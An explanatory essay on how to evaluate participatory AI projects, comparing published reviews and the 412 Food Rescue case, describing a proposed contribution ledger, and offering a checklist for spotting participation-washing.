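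What participants learned is harder to measure. Asking what they can do now that they could not do before is more useful than a satisfaction survey, which will not show what they learned. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 people who organise participation in machine learning projects. One interviewee described people who had doubts about technology policy but lacked the confidence to ask hard questions. Six months after such a project, an evaluator could find out whether any participants have questioned a supplier, spoken at a hearing or explained the system to a neighbour. The evaluator should also ask the developers what they learned, because they are supposed to learn from participants too.

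If the aim was to redistribute power, the evidence comes later, since almost any arrangement can look generous on launch day. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. Its author observes that participation often dissolves once a system launches, and control goes back to whoever built or commissioned it. Yet developers keep retraining the system and extending it to new uses, so there are still decisions to make. A year after launch, an evaluator can ask about three things:

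- The decision: who approved the last update, and who could have stopped it?
- The data: who can grant or refuse access, and have they ever refused?
- The money: who has received any since the launch, how much, and from which budget?

The answers should come from minutes, contracts and accounts rather than the project's plans. In Malawi, the post's author and local partners are building a voice-based system for reporting crises, and they intend community councils to oversee its data, updates and deployment. The plan is promising, but its success will depend on whether a council can delay an update it dislikes and whether anyone still pays for the council's meetings. The author reports that governance costs there, such as travel, translation and compensation, exceed typical AI development budgets.

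### Why one score misleads

An auditor might want to combine these results into a single participation score by giving each project 0 to 10 points for accuracy, influence on the design, freedom to set goals, and control a year later. The labelling project might get 8, 2, 0 and 2, and the tenants' association that turned the model down 0, 0, 8 and 4.

Both projects average 3, although only one was meant to produce an accurate model. To calculate an average, the auditor also has to decide how many points of accuracy make up for a lost point of control. People disagree about that, and separate results let them weigh the aims themselves.

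### What participants could decide in published projects

A project is easier to judge when it can be compared with others. Delgado and colleagues provided a baseline in 2023 by reviewing 80 research papers about participatory AI projects and interviewing 12 of the papers' authors.

| What happened in the project | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The team sought a better user experience | 80 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
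| Participants had input into the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
| The team worked with the same people more than once | 18 |
| Community members stayed involved throughout | 3 |

The zero is partly due to Delgado and colleagues selecting papers that described the design of an AI system, since a group that had considered AI and rejected it would have had no system to describe. This doesn't explain the other low figures, because a team can design an AI system and still let residents choose who represents them. Project leads nearly always chose the participants themselves. One interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends".

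Even these figures may overstate how many affected people took part, because some teams had teachers stand in for children, actors for patients, and a technology company's employees for people from similar backgrounds. Other teams, as at 412 Food Rescue, trained a model on a person's choices and let it vote on their behalf. Such a model can keep voting the same way after the person has changed their mind.

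Mushkani's 2026 atlas of 131 projects gives a much more encouraging picture. It includes 39 community-led projects and only 6 public consultations.

| Where participants had a part | Delgado and colleagues, 80 projects | Mushkani, 131 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose or problem formulation | 8 (10%) | 85 (65%) |
| The model | 8 (10%) | 16 in training (12%), 9 in model development (7%) |

The large gap in the first row is probably mostly due to how the studies selected their cases. Delgado and colleagues included papers that used participatory methods, regardless of how much influence participants had, while Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions.

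The six consultations in the atlas don't show that consultation has become rare, because the count depends on which projects the atlas admitted. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 projects merely consult people and 100 give them real influence. A fair sample of all 1,000 would be about 90% consultation, while a collection that admitted only projects with real influence would contain none.

The two studies also used different sources. Delgado and colleagues searched computing conferences, where most authors are researchers presenting a system. Mushkani also used project websites and public registers, which bring in more charities, city governments and language communities. Practice may also have improved, since nearly three-quarters of the atlas's projects started in 2021 or later, but the comparison can't separate any improvement from the effect of using different sources.

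Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census, because it relies on what organisations publish. The searches were also mainly in English and German, so a project with a communications officer in Toronto was easier to find than one run by volunteers in rural Peru. Mushkani flags 24 of the 131 records for review, many of them policy or oversight projects that are borderline under the atlas's definition.

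The studies roughly agree that few projects opened the model itself to participants. This agreement is more informative than their disagreement, because Mushkani's selection rule favours projects where participants had influence, and Mushkani still found little influence over the model.

In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton (2025) reviewed 95 projects. Mushkani used those projects as one of the atlas's two sources, so the review is not an independent check on the atlas. Magana Arango and Shilton searched in English and Spanish and stopped when new projects no longer added a new region, method or theoretical approach. Their counts are therefore better evidence of the variety of projects than of how common each kind is. North American and European projects made up 52% of the collection, and the most common methods were workshops or working groups (14%) and interviews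 (12%).

The most useful part of Magana Arango and Shilton's review for an evaluator may be the gaps it reports in the available information. Only 57 of the 95 projects described their methods in enough detail for the researchers to match them to stages of development. When the researchers updated their searches in 2024, information about projects in several countries, including Colombia's AI policy website, had disappeared after changes of government.

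The atlas has similar gaps. Mushkani lists 79 projects as active and gives an end date for 29, so at least 23 are neither listed as active nor given an end date. It would be hard to check from public records who controls those systems now. Anyone who plans to judge a project later should save a copy of its promises while they are still online.

### How input gets lost on its way into the data

Cooper and Zafiroglu call their 18 interviewees "participation brokers". The brokers decide who takes part and in what, and turn the results into something developers can use. Their accounts help explain why participants so rarely influence the model and why their contributions are hard to trace.

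Much of the loss happens when a broker has to fit what people say into a data format. A tenant scoring a photo of mould might explain that her son has asthma, that she has reported the mould twice and that the last repair was a coat of paint. The form has space for only one number, so all of this becomes a 4. An accuracy test might show that her 4 improved the model, but the department would still not know how the mould was last repaired.

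Brokers told Cooper and Zafiroglu that participants became frustrated when a conversation about their problems narrowed to the labels a classifier needed. One said that sometimes "the community just doesn't want to engage that way". Several brokers gave tutorials on how the system would use the data. One explained to contributors that their data would be useless unless they recorded objects in different places and kinds of light. Tutorials like these help people provide the data a model needs, but they don't enable the model to use what people wanted to say.

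A project can also lose options before anyone collects data. Several brokers began by demonstrating a working model, because few people could imagine uses for one without seeing it. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite earlier research suggesting that starting this way may rule out the choice not to use machine learning. For a project described as exploratory, an evaluator should check whether the first meeting opened with the community's problems or with a demonstration.

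Most interviewees found model development the hardest stage to open to participants, and some doubted that opening it mattered much. In their view, a team with good labelled data already has most of what it needs, and developers can quickly revise a model once people have judged its output. They preferred to involve people in evaluation. In some projects in the Global South, local experts could decide whether a model was good enough to use.

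This is a fair reason to think the low figures for training are not necessarily a failure, since a say over release may matter more than a say over the training method. The argument is less convincing when developers make value judgements while building the model, as at 412 Food Rescue, where the weight given to poverty affected who got food.

Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed only organisers, and participants may remember the projects differently. They also looked for projects with a good reputation among researchers, and few of their interviewees worked in industry or government. The losses could well be greater in projects that took less care.

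### A ledger of contributions, changes and payments

One of the brokers said that in engineering terms participation "is not traceable". Mushkani's ledger is meant to change this. A worked example shows how it would operate in a consultation where residents use an image generator to picture a new waterfront promenade:

1. Residents notice that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records the complaint, along with the terms on which they agreed to its use and the payment they receive.
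2. Developers change the instructions to the image generator so that it has to show ramps and unbroken paths. They link this change to the complaint.
3. They add a test, which consists of a fixed set of requests and a scoring guide that the residents define. The current version passes.
4. A later version fails the same test. A community representative issues a "capability voucher", which pauses image generation in that organisation until developers fix the problem and the test passes again.
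5. The residents behind the test receive a "participation credit" for catching the fault, which the organisation can convert into payment under its own rules.

Mushkani checked the public documents of four urban planning projects connected with Montreal to see what projects already record. None fully specified the terms of consent or which contributions led to which changes, and only one gave the terms of payment. Mushkani had co-written papers about at least three of the four, so these gaps can appear even when a researcher cares about participation.

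The repeated test is the best part of the design because each new version of the model has to meet the residents' original request. Otherwise, developers might replace the model and lose the improvement because nobody remembered that residents had asked for it. An evaluator could also use the results as evidence of who still had influence a year later.

So far the ledger is only a specification. Mushkani has checked that sample entries fit the format, but has not reported testing the ledger in a working public system. A voucher would bind only the organisation that adopted it, so residents could pause the city's use of an image generator but could not make the company behind it change the model.

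Mushkani also acknowledges that the ledger could do harm. Organisations might fill in the fields without sharing any power. Managers might use the entries to track participants or penalise dissent, and contributors might submit poor tests to collect credits. Pseudonyms and limits on credits would reduce some of these risks.

Pandey and Saxena's objection that formal records filter out dissent applies to the ledger too. Developers can turn "the path must be continuous" into a test, but not "stop using generated images to consult us", because no future version of the image generator could pass. A voucher could pause the tool, but in Mushkani's example the pause ends when the test passes. Participants can therefore set conditions for the system more easily than they can refuse it. An auditor who counted only the contributions that led to changes might rate the project highly and overlook everyone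 who wanted it to end.

This is a reason to add to the ledger rather than abandon it, because without a record residents would struggle to show that officials had ignored them. An organisation could record demands to stop separately and set a deadline for answering them publicly, though the answer could still be no. Evaluators should also speak to people who refused, left early or never came, since the records probably contain little about them.

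### A checklist for participation-washing

The seventeen questions that Birhane and colleagues wrote for planners cover:

- whether the goals support the community's interests, and whether participants can question the tool's existence
- how the team will build trust, and whether it understands distrust in its historical context
- how it will deal with differences in power, both between itself and participants and among participants
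- whether discussion is open, allows disagreement and amounts to more than a set of individual experiences
- how participants experience the process, what they own and how they benefit
- when they join, and whether the engagement is a single event or continues
- whether they can refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their community
- whether their input can change earlier decisions, the data or the plans for evaluation.

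Someone judging a finished project needs a shorter list of questions, with answers she can check. Writing down the organisers' public claims first lets her compare the answers with them. The table condenses the seventeen questions into seven and applies them to the matching software that Lee and colleagues designed with 412 Food Rescue.

| Question | Warning sign | 412 Food Rescue |
|---|---|---|
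| Could participants question whether the tool should exist? | The invitation already names the product | No, the non-profit had already decided that it wanted matching software |
| When did they join, and which decisions were still open? | Only the screen or the wording could change | They joined before anyone wrote the software, and they set the weights and each group's share of the votes, but researchers chose the eight factors |
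| Did disagreement affect the result? | Organisers can't name an inconvenient suggestion that they accepted | Yes, the software combined conflicting views by vote |
| How did the team handle differences in power? | Organisers invited people they knew, or those with most at stake were missing | Poorly in some respects, since staff held 46 of the 100 votes and the people who eat the food took no part |
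| What did participants own or gain? | They got thanks and the organiser got publicity | They got $10 an hour, and a simulation suggested that food would reach more organisations |
| Could they refuse or leave without harm? | People lose a service if they decline | A food pantry could turn down a delivery, but the software used the models of eight people who left before checking them |
| Who had a say after launch? | Contact ends when the system goes live | Unknown, because the researchers published before the software was in use |

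A bad answer matters when it contradicts the project's claim about participation, but it is not proof of participation-washing. The evidence supports saying that donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff decided how the software should weigh need against distance. The people who eat the food had no part in that decision, so the evidence would not support saying that the community decided how to share its food.

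Magana Arango and Shilton include the project among "grassroots efforts". That description is too generous, given who chose to build the software and how many votes the staff held. The reviewers had no obvious reason to flatter the project, so a description can be inflated without anyone meaning to mislead.

The unanswered question of who controlled the rules after launch would matter most if 412 Food Rescue claimed to have shared power. If staff could later change the weights on their own, the participants would have designed the first version of the rules but gained no lasting control over them.
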